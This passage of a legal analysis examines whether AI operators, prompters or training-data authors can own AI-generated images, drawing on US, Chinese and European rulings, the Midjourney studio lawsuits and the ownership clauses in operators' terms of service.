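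The templates matter too, because in writing them Tencent's team decided how a market report should begin, in what order it should cover the sectors and which phrases it could use. Readers could see those decisions in the published text. Nobody at an image company has made comparable decisions about a jazz poster that its model generates. An operator that sells access to a general-purpose model is therefore closer to the developer in *Feilin*, who got no rights in the output.

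A deployer could more easily make a claim like Tencent's. If the poster app's designers created a layout for jazz nights, fixed the palette, wrote the full prompt and let customers enter only the date, the Shenzhen court's reasoning would support a claim by the software firm. The operator would still have no rights in the poster unless its contract with the firm granted them, as Tencent's licence did for its Shenzhen subsidiary.

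## Should the rights go to the person who writes the prompt?

People who think the operator should not own the fox often think the café owner should, because she asked for it. If she is the author, the operator can have only the rights she transfers, and most operators' terms instead pass any rights in the output to the user.

In her 1986 paper *Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works*, the American law professor Pamela Samuelson argued for giving the rights to the user. At the time, few programs could produce anything people would pay for. In her 2025 column *AI Authorship Revisited*, she writes that the question of ownership remained a "toy problem" until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

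### Samuelson's four candidates

Samuelson considered whether the rights should go to the machine, the programmer, the user or nobody. She rejected the machine because copyright is an incentive and a machine doesn't need one. The programmer had a better claim, having given the machine its abilities. But according to *Copyright in Generative Deep Learning* (2021), she thought that a programmer creates only "the potentiality for the creation of the output, but not its actuality". An image that a program could generate doesn't exist until somebody asks for it.

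The user is there when the output appears. In *Fostering Expressive Knowledge*, an article on Canadian law, Racine (2020) recounts that Samuelson considered users best placed to judge the output's quality and improve it, so she wanted them to have the power to exploit it. She accepted that nobody needs copyright as a reward for clicking a button, but argued that people who own a work have a reason to put it into circulation. She compared the user to an employer, who owns what the staff make under the rule for works made for hire, without taking part in the creative process.

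Other scholars have used the same comparison to pick a different owner. Some would treat the programmer or the program's owner as the employer, because they think these are the people who need an incentive. Timothy Butler, who wrote shortly before Samuelson, would have divided the rights among the user, the program's owner and the programmer.

In a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Samuelson gave two further practical reasons for giving users the rights. Users have usually paid for the software already, so its owner has been rewarded. Officials and judges also generally won't be able to tell a machine's work from a person's. For example, the artist Jason Allen did not mention AI in his 2022 application, and the US Copyright Office found out only because the picture had made national news.

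Samuelson's argument about circulation is weak for the café owner, who made the poster to fill her café and would have put it up even if anyone in town could copy it. The argument is stronger for a small record label that generates a song and pays to promote it, because a rival could release the same song without that expense. Racine points out that Samuelson mostly had in mind "raw output" that a person would rework before publishing, and mentioned a "flawless" machine-made work only as a possibility. But anyone who reworks a draft can already claim authorship of the changes, so Samuelson's proposal matters most for finished pictures, which she barely discussed.

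She was also answering the policy question of who should have the rights if someone must. Copyright offices and courts usually first ask whether a person created any expression, and most prompters have failed that test.

### Comic books and cheese

The US Copyright Office first faced this question with modern image models in the case of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel by Kris Kashtanova. Kashtanova described a process of trial and error with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". In February 2023 the Office replaced the original registration with a narrower one, which covered the text and the way Kashtanova had selected and arranged the pictures and words on each page, but not the pictures themselves. The Office added that Kashtanova's own edits to a picture could count as human authorship.

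One prompt in the file asked for a hologram of an elderly, curly-haired woman called Raya inside a Star Trek spaceship. Midjourney produced a woman who was not elderly in a generic science-fiction interior. It also determined whether there would be a viewscreen and what would be on it. Under the new registration, other people may copy the picture of Raya but not reprint the page it appears on.

Courts had already protected human editing of material from a source that could not be an author. Samuelson's column describes a dispute over *A Course in Miracles*. The Copyright Office refused an application that named Jesus as the author and accepted one that named "Anonymous". In 2000 an American court upheld the copyright because people had been creative in selecting and arranging the material. In 1927 an English court went further and treated a medium who claimed to take dictation from a spirit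 as the author, because the medium had "translated" the message into English. The medium at least chose the English words, whereas the café owner did not choose the fox's lines.

The Office extended the principle of selection and arrangement to a single picture in January 2025, when it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI image company Invoke, started with a generated picture of a woman's face and reworked it with inpainting about 35 times. Each time he marked an area, described what should go there and chose among the results. The Office at first refused registration, but granted it after Keirsey supplied a time-lapse video of the process. The registration covers the "selection, coordination, and arrangement of material generated by artificial intelligence".

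Keirsey's rights are like those of someone who makes a collage from pictures that anyone may use. He can object if a rival copies the whole composition, but not if the rival copies only the spaghetti. His success still shows that an artist can get a copyright in the United States without drawing anything, if there is a record of which pieces the artist chose and where each one went.

### Allen's 624 prompts

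The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 16 January, describes how Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. He entered prompts in Midjourney at least 624 times and got four images each time, or about 2,500 in all. He chose one, had the system produce four variations on it and chose again. He then touched up the picture in Photoshop and increased its resolution. The finished image won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair.

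The Office offered to register Allen's own changes if he excluded the image Midjourney had generated. He declined, so the Office refused his application, and it refused again both times he asked it to reconsider. He sued in a federal court in Colorado in September 2024, and in August 2025 he asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The law professor Edward Lee filed a brief in his support, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. Although Allen had no registration, he was about to start selling oil-print reproductions when he filed his motion, according to 404 Media's *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist*.

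Allen argues that originality is a low bar and that his prize-winning picture easily clears it. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* adds that he compares Midjourney to a camera and relies on the Oscar Wilde photograph case. He says the picture reflects his conception because he selected the scene, the elements and the tone and refined them over 600 times. He defends his claim to the parts he did not foresee by arguing that artists have long been able to adopt happy accidents as their own. He also accuses the Office of turning a 1965 remark by its head into a legal requirement.

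The Office replies that it never found the picture uncreative, but objects that much of the creativity was not Allen's. By his own description, his prompts covered matters such as the overall subject, tone, use of colours and "style/era", which the Office regards as ideas. Rejecting hundreds of pictures did not make him the author of the next one, any more than an art collector who turns down several attempts becomes the painter of the one she accepts.

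Two earlier disputes between customers and the people they hired raised a similar question. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data. The Ninth Circuit held that she was not an author because she wrote none of the code. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings, and the court held that he was not an author either.

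The Office also draws on Midjourney's own guidance. Midjourney told users to keep prompts short and simple, and said that anything they left out would be "randomized" and that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pitchers that differed in shape, in shade of green and in the colour of the owl's eyes. A prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several bunnies with high ears, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy.

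These examples show a good deal about Midjourney in 2022 but less about Allen, whose prompts were presumably longer than three words. Nobody can check, because he refused to disclose them. He said that revealing them could be like explaining a magic trick, which seems far less impressive once the audience knows how it works. Keeping the prompts secret may be a sensible way to protect a technique, but they were Allen's best evidence for his claim to the Office that his words had determined the picture.

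The cases about hired programmers and designers support the Office less than it suggests, because when a customer lost a claim of authorship in them, someone else could be the author. But if Allen loses, nobody will own what Midjourney generated. US law allows this result, although Samuelson feared that it would discourage people from circulating machine-made works. Allen's reproductions suggest that this fear may be exaggerated.

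A ruling may settle little about prompts in general. The judge must interpret the Copyright Act independently but defer to the Office on the facts, and could decide the case on the narrow ground that Allen would not exclude material he had not made. The Office argues that even if he wins, the court can only send his application back for reconsideration. McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection* predicted a decision in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and had not ended by July.

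The Office says in a footnote that Allen's case does not concern models released since early 2025, which let people change a picture step by step in plain English. Nothing showed that Allen's first 623 prompts had affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. He could only accept each picture whole or reject it and try again. With the newer models, the 624th instruction can start from the picture that the 623rd produced.

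### Chinese courts ask for the working notes

Chinese courts have been more willing to treat prompting as creative work, beginning with *Li v. Liu*. In February 2023 Li used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. Liu used it, without Li's watermark, to illustrate a poem she published online. The Beijing Internet Court held in November 2023 that the picture was a work protected by copyright and that Li was its author, because he had chosen the prompts and their order, set the parameters and kept adjusting until he was satisfied. Liu had to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

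The court ruled out the model as the author because only people and organisations can be authors under Chinese law. It also ruled out the model's designers, because they had not intended to create this picture or decided what would be in it. In the court's view, they had invested in building a tool for making pictures. The court also noted that the designers claimed no rights in the output in their licence.

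This is the most direct answer any court has given on an operator's claim to a picture that someone else prompted. The court's reasoning about intention does not depend on the licence, so an operator that claimed ownership in its terms would still have to explain how it authored the picture. That reasoning is also consistent with the Tencent ruling, in which the same company prepared the software and decided what the software would write about.

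In later Chinese rulings, protection depended heavily on evidence of how the picture was made. In 2025 a court in Changshu protected a picture of a heart whose maker had generated it with Midjourney, revised it in Photoshop and could show its successive versions. The protection covered only the picture itself, so others could still build a large physical heart based on the same idea. A court in Zhangjiagang, in the same province, refused to protect a designer's Midjourney pictures of children's chairs with butterfly wings. He could not reproduce the pictures or supply records of how he had arrived at them.

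The Beijing Internet Court was similarly strict in 2025, in a case about a picture of a cat-shaped crystal pendant. It held that people who claim copyright in AI-generated pictures must explain their creative thinking and back it up with records of their prompts, selections and changes. The claimant had not kept the original records, and the court did not accept a reconstruction made afterwards.

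Allen would probably lose in Beijing today if he kept his prompts secret. Asking for records makes sense, since anyone can invent a story about how a picture was made. Asking a claimant to reproduce the picture makes less sense. Someone who wrote only three words may be able to produce the same chair again if they saved the prompt, the settings and the seed, while someone who spent a week revising may fail because the service has updated its model.

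### European courts and the expression engine

In 2021, P. Bernt Hugenholtz and João Pedro Quintais applied the EU's test of free and creative choices to AI. They divided the making of a work into conception (planning it), execution (producing a draft) and redaction (editing, selecting and finishing). They argued that a person could make enough creative choices in conception and redaction to meet the test, even if a machine carried out most of the execution. On this view a prompter can be an author, but only if those choices show up in the result.

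In *Copyright and the Expression Engine*, Hugenholtz focuses on the line between ideas and expression. A traditional author has an idea and then works out how to express it. A generative model does the second step, so a person who supplies only the idea has contributed nothing that copyright protects. The café owner is in this position. She could claim rights in any part of the picture only if her prompt contained expression of its own and that expression appeared in the picture.

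National courts have mostly reached results that fit this analysis. In 2023 a Prague court dismissed a man's claim after a law firm copied a picture he had made for his website with the image generator DALL-E. He had asked for two parties signing a business contract in a formal setting, with only their hands visible. The court held that he had not proved he was the author, and indicated that his prompt was at most a theme or an idea.

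In February 2026 the local court in Munich refused copyright for logos that a man had generated with prompts. It accepted that prompting could produce a protected work if the person's creative choices dominated the result and were visible in it, but general instructions and hours of revision were not enough. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of effort in *Feist*, although German and American copyright law have different roots.

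Italy's highest court had been more favorable to digital artists in 2023, in a dispute over a flower that an architect had created with software and that the broadcaster RAI used as scenery for the Sanremo song festival. The judges said that using software did not by itself rule out creativity, and that a court would have to examine how far the software had taken over the artist's work. The flower was a fractal, a pattern that a program generates from a formula, so the case did not involve a program trained on other people's work. In 2025 Italy wrote into its copyright law that works made with the help of AI are protected if they result from the author's own intellectual work. None of these decisions considered whether the operator should own output that the prompter cannot own.

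### When the creativity is in the question

Even where prompters succeed in claiming copyright, it may be worth little. In *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, Lemley (2024) argues that people will increasingly be creative in asking the right questions, while AI does most of the work of producing the answers, which are what copyright rewards. The person may contribute little except an idea, and nobody can own the detailed expression because a machine produced it.

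This also disrupts how courts detect copying. Copyright owners seldom have a witness to the copying, so courts usually infer it from the defendant's access to the work and the similarity of the two works. If a rival café types the same nine words into the same app, the model's usual tendencies may produce another fox with a double bass under a lamp. The two posters would look alike, although the rival has never seen the first one. If the rival instead finds the café owner's carefully written prompt online and pastes it in, a new seed may produce an older fox playing a piano. The rival would have copied the only thing the café owner created, but a court comparing the posters would see little similarity.

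Lemley concludes that courts may have to abandon their test for infringement or apply it very differently. Protecting the prompt instead of the image would not help the café owner much, because her right would cover an idea for a picture, and everyone who wanted a musical fox would need her permission. That leaves her with a thin copyright, which could stop a rival from photocopying her poster but not from making a similar one. Exact copying is at least easy to prove, since two posters are unlikely to share every leaf on the cobbles by chance.

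Lemley and those who want strong rights for prompters disagree mainly about whether writing a good prompt is more like making the work or commissioning it. *Prompting the E-Brushes* argues that it is more like making the work, and defends the conclusion reached in the 1970s that the user of a computer is the author. Elmahjub objects to the comparison with a brush because painters don't leave a brush to finish the painting by statistical inference. The answer probably varies from picture to picture, as three versions of the fox poster show.

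### One line, 500 words and an edited poster

In the first version, which is what actually happened, the café owner typed nine words, the system supplied the scene, and she chose one poster out of four. She would have no copyright in the fox in the United States, or in the EU under the reasoning of the courts in Prague and Munich. A Chinese court would probably deny her copyright as well, since she has no record of creative work beyond the nine words. In the United Kingdom she might still own the copyright under the rule for computer-generated works, if a court accepts that the rule can be used.

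In the second version she writes 500 words. She gives the fox a torn left ear and a green waistcoat with one brass button missing, says that he plays with his eyes shut, puts the lamp behind his shoulder and has the leaves blow from right to left. She is the author of that text, and a rival who copied it would infringe her copyright. Whether she has rights in the picture is a harder question. The US Copyright Office says that even detailed directions are not enough, and its *S.O.S.* case supports that view. Yet the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman's point about detailed plots extends to characters, since a painter who paints a novelist's distinctive character may need permission. Copyright could likewise protect the fox as a part of her text that is reproduced in the picture. That would give her a claim against someone who copied the fox, but not against someone who copied only the brushwork,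 the cobbles or the lighting.

By a rough calculation, even a long prompt determines only a tiny fraction of a picture. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that written English carries about one bit of information per letter, because readers can guess much of what comes next. At that rate a 500-word prompt holds about 3,000 bits. The nine-word prompt holds perhaps 50 to 100, since a string of keywords is less predictable than ordinary prose. A Midjourney seed, picked from about four billion numbers, holds 32 bits, so on this crude count chance contributed between a third and two-thirds as much to the one-line poster as she did. A compressed picture of poster quality takes up several million bits, and apart from a few settings, the weights supply everything that the prompt and the seed do not determine. Copyright doesn't depend on the number of bits, and much of the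 data describes texture that nobody would call creative. But by this measure the long prompt contains at least 30 times as much of her own choice as the short one.

In the third version she edits the result. If she repaints the waistcoat by hand and redraws the lamp, and those changes are creative, she owns them in every country discussed here, and the Office would register them if she disclaimed the rest. If she builds the scene from separately generated pieces, as Keirsey did, she can claim the arrangement.

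Editing by instruction falls between the two, and neither the Office nor a US court has settled it. Suppose she tells a newer model to move the lamp to the left, then to thin out the leaves, then to tilt the fox's head towards the bass, and continues for 40 steps, while the model leaves everything else as it was. She resembles the art collector in that she only gives directions, but she is more like Keirsey, because she makes each decision about what goes where, and those decisions remain in the final poster. Unlike Allen, she does not have to accept or reject whole pictures. The Office could still object that her instructions are only ideas, which the model turns into expression, but Keirsey also described what he wanted and left the drawing to a model. He marked the area to change with a mouse and she names it in words, and it would be odd to protect only his work for that reason.

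Her copyright would cover the composition that those 40 decisions produced. A rival café would infringe it by reprinting the poster with a new date, but probably not by cutting out the fox and placing him in a snowy forest, unless she had also specified the torn ear and the missing button.

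## Do the authors of the training data have a better claim than the operator?

The operator, the deployer and the café owner all struggle to identify any expression of their own in the fox. The illustrators and photographers whose pictures trained the model did create a great deal of expression, but their claim to the poster depends on whether any of that expression is still recognisable in it.

### Influence, style and copying

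In the United States, a copyright owner controls derivative works, which the Copyright Act defines as works "based upon one or more preexisting works", such as translations, film versions and abridgements. Every output is based on the whole training set in the everyday sense, because each picture in the set shifted the model's weights a little. Some authors have therefore argued that every output is a derivative work of everything the model learned from.

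American judges have not accepted that a model's output can be a derivative work of its training data without resembling it. They follow *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984), in which Lisa Litchfield claimed that the film *E.T.* derived from her musical about aliens stranded on Earth. The Ninth Circuit held that a work is derivative only if it takes so much protected expression that it would infringe if made without permission. Litchfield lost because the two works shared little beyond an idea. In 2023 the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* argued that they did not need to show any resemblance between their books and the outputs of Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed and dismissed that claim.

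A shared style is not enough to support a claim either. Artists who sued Stability AI, Midjourney and others complained about images "in the style" of their works. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) reports that Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their original claims in October 2023 but let the artists amend them to clarify who had infringed which work.

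Similar style can still help an artist prove infringement when someone has also copied specific details of a picture. In 1987 a New York judge ruled that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover showing the world as a Manhattanite sees it. Anyone was free to draw a city dweller's narrow view of the world, but the poster also repeated the façades and ornaments of Steinberg's buildings in a strikingly similar style.

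Suppose an illustrator sees the jazz poster and thinks its fox was copied from one of her pictures. She would first have to prove the copying, and finding the picture in the training data would help a good deal. The café owner could not defend herself by saying she had never seen the picture, because US law doesn't require an infringer to know she is copying. A court would then ignore features that many pictures share, such as an animal in a waistcoat, and compare the rest, perhaps the face, the pose and a notch in one ear. If nothing distinctive matches, the picture at most influenced the poster, which is not infringement.

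Owners of famous characters have an easier case because a new picture of a character can infringe without matching any earlier picture. If the café owner had asked for a picture of Shrek playing the double bass, the poster would be a derivative work even if nobody had ever drawn Shrek with a bass.

### An unauthorised *Rocky IV*

Section 103 of the Copyright Act allows copyright in derivative works, but only in what the new author added. If a work uses existing copyrighted material, the section also denies protection to "any part of the work in which such material has been used unlawfully". When Congress passed the current Act, a House committee gave two examples of how this works. Someone who translates a novel without permission gets no copyright in the translation. The owner of a poetry anthology, however, can still sue a person who copies the whole book, even if one of the poems was included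 without permission.

The best-known case on this provision is *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989). After seeing *Rocky III*, Timothy Anderson wrote a 31-page outline for a sequel and pitched it to the studio. Sylvester Stallone's *Rocky IV* came out in 1985, and Anderson sued, saying that the film used his story. A federal judge found that copyright protected Rocky and the other main characters, and that Anderson had used them without permission. Anderson argued that he should at least own the parts he had invented. The judge rejected this because the borrowed characters appeared throughout the outline, which made it more like the translation than the anthology.

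The Seventh Circuit applied the same rule in 2000 to a man who had built a guitar shaped like the symbol that the musician Prince used as his name. He could not sue Prince for using a similar guitar.

If the jazz fox is recognisably the illustrator's, the operator is in Anderson's position. Even if a court counted the operator as an author, it would probably get no copyright in the poster, because the fox dominates the image. The same would be true of the café owner, even if she had written a 500-word prompt. A gallery of 10,000 posters would be closer to the anthology, so one infringing fox would not affect any rights the operator had in the rest.

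But under Section 103 the illustrator owns only her fox. She can stop anyone from printing a picture that contains it, including the operator, the café owner and the rival café. Once the fox is gone, anyone can copy the cobbles and the street lamp. Her claim is much better than the operator's, but it only lets her stop others from using the poster.

### What the training cases mean for outputs

Section 103 penalises only unlawful use. Some unlicensed copying is lawful in the United States as fair use, a defence that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market for the original. In *Keeling v. Hars* (2015), the Second Circuit held that a playwright owned what she had added in her unlicensed stage parody of the film *Point Break*, because the parody was fair use.

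AI companies also rely on fair use to defend training. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training the chatbot Claude on books was fair use, but that Anthropic must face trial over copies it had downloaded from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, which paid authors for the copying but gave them no share in what Claude writes. The authors had not complained that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, so the case did not decide who could own Claude's outputs.

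Chhabria ruled for Meta two days after Alsup's decision, but he thought that training without permission would often be unlawful. In a passage that the law firm McDermott quotes, he said his ruling meant only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and had failed to gather the right evidence. The judges also disagreed about outputs that compete with an author's books without copying them. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule* explains that Chhabria counted such competition as harm under fair use, while Alsup did not. On Chhabria's view, an author can use outputs she doesn't own as evidence that the training was unlawful.

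The first appellate ruling came on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' victory in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross, a start-up, had developed a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the judges for holding that the headnotes are copyrightable. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other parties to test the reasoning in pending AI suits almost immediately.

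Ross's tool answered questions with existing court opinions, which nobody owns, and did not show users the headnotes. So although Ross infringed copyright in building the tool, its results contained none of the copied expression. Thomson Reuters could claim compensation for the copying, but not ownership of the search results.

The same reasoning applies to the fox. If a court found that the operator had trained its model unlawfully, the illustrators could seek damages and perhaps an order against the model itself, but they still would not own a fox that contains nothing of theirs. Section 103 concerns works that employ existing material, and a poster with no recognisable borrowing does not seem to employ any, so the section probably does not deny copyright in every output of an unlawfully trained model. Ukraine's separate right for computer-generated objects has a vaguer condition about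 works used in generating them, which leaves more room to argue that unlawful training rules out protection for every output.

Fair use in training does not settle the matter in the operator's favour either, because a model could learn lawfully from an illustrator's picture and then produce a near-copy that infringes. This distinction came up when Judge Eumi Lee heard the music publishers' case against Anthropic over song lyrics. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that she made no ruling after the hearing on 21 October 2026. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she said "mash-up" lyrics from an AI might be fair use. At a later hearing she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Her difficulty is understandable,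 because a model can produce a word-for-word chorus, a parody and an unrelated song, and each needs its own analysis.

Some people would give every author in the training data a share in each output, but the shares would be tiny. If the café owner paid a dollar for her poster and that dollar were split equally among the two billion pictures used to train a model like Stable Diffusion, a photographer with 1,000 of those pictures would earn one dollar only after two million such posters. The café owner would also have more co-owners than she could trace. Authors who want payment for their influence would do better to seek it for the training, when their work was copied.

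### Who makes the picture?

The authors' rights also affect whether an operator should want to own outputs. A company that makes an infringing copy is directly liable for it. Holding a company liable for a copy its customer made is harder, so operators want courts to find that the customer made the copy.

In the leading case, *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit considered the cable company Cablevision's plan to let customers record programmes on its servers instead of on a box at home. Television and film companies argued that Cablevision would be making the copies. The court decided that the customer would make them by choosing a programme and pressing the record button, just as with a home video recorder. It distinguished between asking an employee to copy something and giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically. Cablevision's part in the copying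 lacked what lawyers call volitional conduct.

An operator can say that its model also obeys commands automatically. However, a video recorder copies the programme the customer picked, whereas an image model might give the café owner an illustrator's fox she had never heard of. The Second Circuit also left open whether a company could be directly liable for a copy someone else made if it contributed enough to making it.

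Hollywood studios made this point about missing instructions when they sued MiniMax, the company behind the image and video generator Hailuo AI. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), they alleged that outputs showing their characters often contained "extensive nuance and detail" that the prompts had not specified. The court refused to dismiss the case. An operator claiming the jazz poster would make the same argument, that the system supplied what the prompt left out, but this argument also helps an illustrator sue the operator.

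Being responsible for a copy does not make anyone an author, as the Munich case about song lyrics showed. But an operator that claims to be the author can hardly avoid responsibility for any copying in the work. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, a dispute over a charity's sculpture, the Supreme Court described an author as the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression. An operator that claims to have done this for the café owner's poster is claiming to have made it. If the fox turns out to be the illustrator's, the operator has made an infringing picture.

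The operator could not easily claim only the harmless pictures, because the same process produces all of them. If it authored a billion images and one in 100,000 infringed, it would be directly liable for 10,000 images. If each copied a different registered work, damages would be $7.5 million at the usual statutory minimum of $750 per work, and $1.5 billion at the maximum of $150,000 for wilful infringement. In return, the operator would own the copyright in a vast number of images that hardly anyone wants to copy.

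A cautious operator could instead treat the user as the author and require her to transfer her rights, which would avoid any admission about who made the picture. But the operator would get only the rights she had, and in the United States a nine-word prompt gives her none.

### After *Cox*

In March 2026 the Supreme Court made it more useful for an operator to show that its users make the outputs. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, over customers who shared pirated songs. Cox had received more than 163,000 infringement notices and cut off only a handful of subscribers, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*. The Court unanimously held that Cox was not contributorily liable. Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* explains that a provider is now contributorily liable only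 if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

The New York Times then gave up its contributory claim against OpenAI (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026). An operator whose users count as the makers is now fairly safe from this kind of claim if it does not advertise infringing uses. The court let the inducement claim against MiniMax go ahead because the company had allegedly promoted Hailuo AI with generated pictures of the studios' superheroes.

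Copyright holders can still claim vicarious liability, which applies to a company that could have stopped the infringement and profited directly from it. The Supreme Court declined to review that issue in *Cox* (Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2026)). An operator that charges a subscription and can filter its outputs may be more exposed to this claim than an internet provider. None of these limits protects a company that is directly liable, and an operator that claimed to author the outputs would in effect be arguing that it is.

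### The studios and Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. Disney, Universal and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a filing that helps the judge plan the case, sets out both sides' positions. The studios called the service a "virtual vending machine" for pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek. They said that Midjourney itself makes the infringing pictures and was blaming its subscribers for its own conduct. In case the court disagrees, they also claimed that Midjourney is liable for its subscribers' infringement.

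Midjourney replied that its users, not the company, prompt the tool. It said users had created more than a billion images, that the vast majority had nothing to do with the studios' works, and that many of the rest were commentary or non-commercial fan art. It listed volitional conduct among the issues for the court. It also wants the protection US law gives online services that host other people's material and remove infringing items on request, and complained that the studios had never used its removal procedure.

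Every part of this defence depends on the pictures being the users' creations. If Midjourney had claimed copyright in them, the studios could cite that claim against it, and the company would have trouble arguing that it merely hosts them for others.

The studios' vending machine comparison is better than the video recorder one in that a vending machine company decides what to put in the machine, but worse in that nobody at Midjourney loaded a finished picture of Shrek for each customer. The studios' best evidence may be a filter that they say blocked users from animating some pictures of the studios' characters when Midjourney launched video. They say Midjourney removed it about two months later. If so, Midjourney could have stopped some infringing videos and chose not to, which supports vicarious liability whoever made the pictures.

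In July 2026 Midjourney asked the court to reject the contributory claim because of *Cox*, arguing that a service is not liable merely because some users exploit it (MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026)). The studios answered that the motion did not address vicarious liability and that their complaints were full of allegations of intent (MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026)).

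Midjourney must also hand over its training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that on 29 September a magistrate judge approved a procedure for copying all the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models into storage that the studios' lawyers control. The studios can then search the data for their own films. An independent illustrator could rarely afford such a search.

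### Having it both ways

Critics accuse operators of inconsistency because the companies copied other people's works without asking, yet many of them forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models. They argue that if a model may learn from a novelist's books because it takes only patterns, a rival model should be allowed to learn from a chatbot's answers for the same reason.

Operators can reply that they are enforcing a contract. Their customers agreed to the terms, whereas most authors had no agreement with the companies that copied their works. This is a fair legal distinction but a less persuasive moral one, because many websites had terms of their own against automated copying.

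Operators have a better reply, which is that a rival training on a chatbot's answers wants to build another chatbot, while a novel and a chatbot serve different purposes. They can point to Ross, which built a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw and lost in court. But authors say chatbots do compete with them. *US copyright owners seek fresh take on transformative fair use* (Whitford, 2026) describes briefs in which copyright owners accept that ChatGPT has novel uses but argue that it can still substitute for the works it learned from. If Chhabria's view of market harm prevails, operators will find it harder to distinguish their own training from their rivals'.

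Midjourney makes a similar accusation against the studios. It says that their employees and visual-effects contractors use Midjourney professionally, and that the studios "cannot have it both ways". *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some information about their own use of AI but refused Midjourney's broader requests. The studios' use of AI has little to do with whether they own Shrek. A studio can use an image model for a background and still object when the same model draws its characters for someone else.

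The charge of inconsistency against operators would be much stronger if they claimed copyright in outputs. At present, an operator can say that it is only enforcing its contract with customers. If it owned the copyright and sued a rival for training on the outputs, it would have to argue that training on protected works is unlawful while defending its own training on them as fair use.

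## What can operators control by contract without owning the output?

An operator that claimed to be the author of its model's outputs would struggle to prove it and would invite infringement suits. Most operators instead say that users own the outputs, but limit what users may do with them through terms of service. Unlike copyright, these terms bind only the people who agreed to them. Operators use them mainly to stop rivals from training new models on their models' answers, and it is doubtful how many of the restrictions courts would enforce.

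### Who "owns" the output

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) all leave ownership with the user, on varying conditions. The table compares them with the terms of Google and the music generator Suno. Google's wording dates from early 2025 and comes from Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025).

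| Operator | Who owns the output | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The user; OpenAI assigns its rights, "if any" | Other users may receive similar output |
| Anthropic | The user gets Anthropic's rights, "if any" | The user must comply with the terms |
| Google (Gemini API) | Google "won't claim ownership" | Google may generate the same content for others |
| Midjourney | The user, "to the fullest extent possible" under the law | Companies with revenue above $1 million a year need a Pro or Mega plan |
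| Suno | Paying subscribers; Suno keeps songs from free accounts | Free users may not use their songs commercially |

OpenAI warns that other users may receive similar output, so it promises nobody an exclusive picture. If ChatGPT gave two cafés nearly identical fox posters, OpenAI would treat each café as the owner of its own, and neither could use OpenAI's terms against the other.

In return, Midjourney takes a permanent, royalty-free licence to copy, adapt and distribute users' images and whatever they put into the system. Images are public by default, and other users may remix them. The licence matters most for uploads. If the café owner drew a fox by hand and uploaded it, she would own the copyright in the drawing, but Midjourney could go on using it after she cancelled her subscription. Anthropic trains models on its customers' conversations unless they opt out, and even then it keeps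 the right to train on conversations that they rate or that it flags for safety review.

Midjourney does take full ownership of one kind of work, the translations of its website that users volunteer. These users must sign over all their rights in the translations, which have a copyright worth taking because people write them.

Some operators have also kept, or tried to keep, ownership of the outputs of customers who pay little or nothing. A post on an Apple developer forum, *Can I use the images generated by Midjourney in my project?*, quotes earlier Midjourney terms under which non-paying users did not own their images and received only a non-commercial Creative Commons licence.

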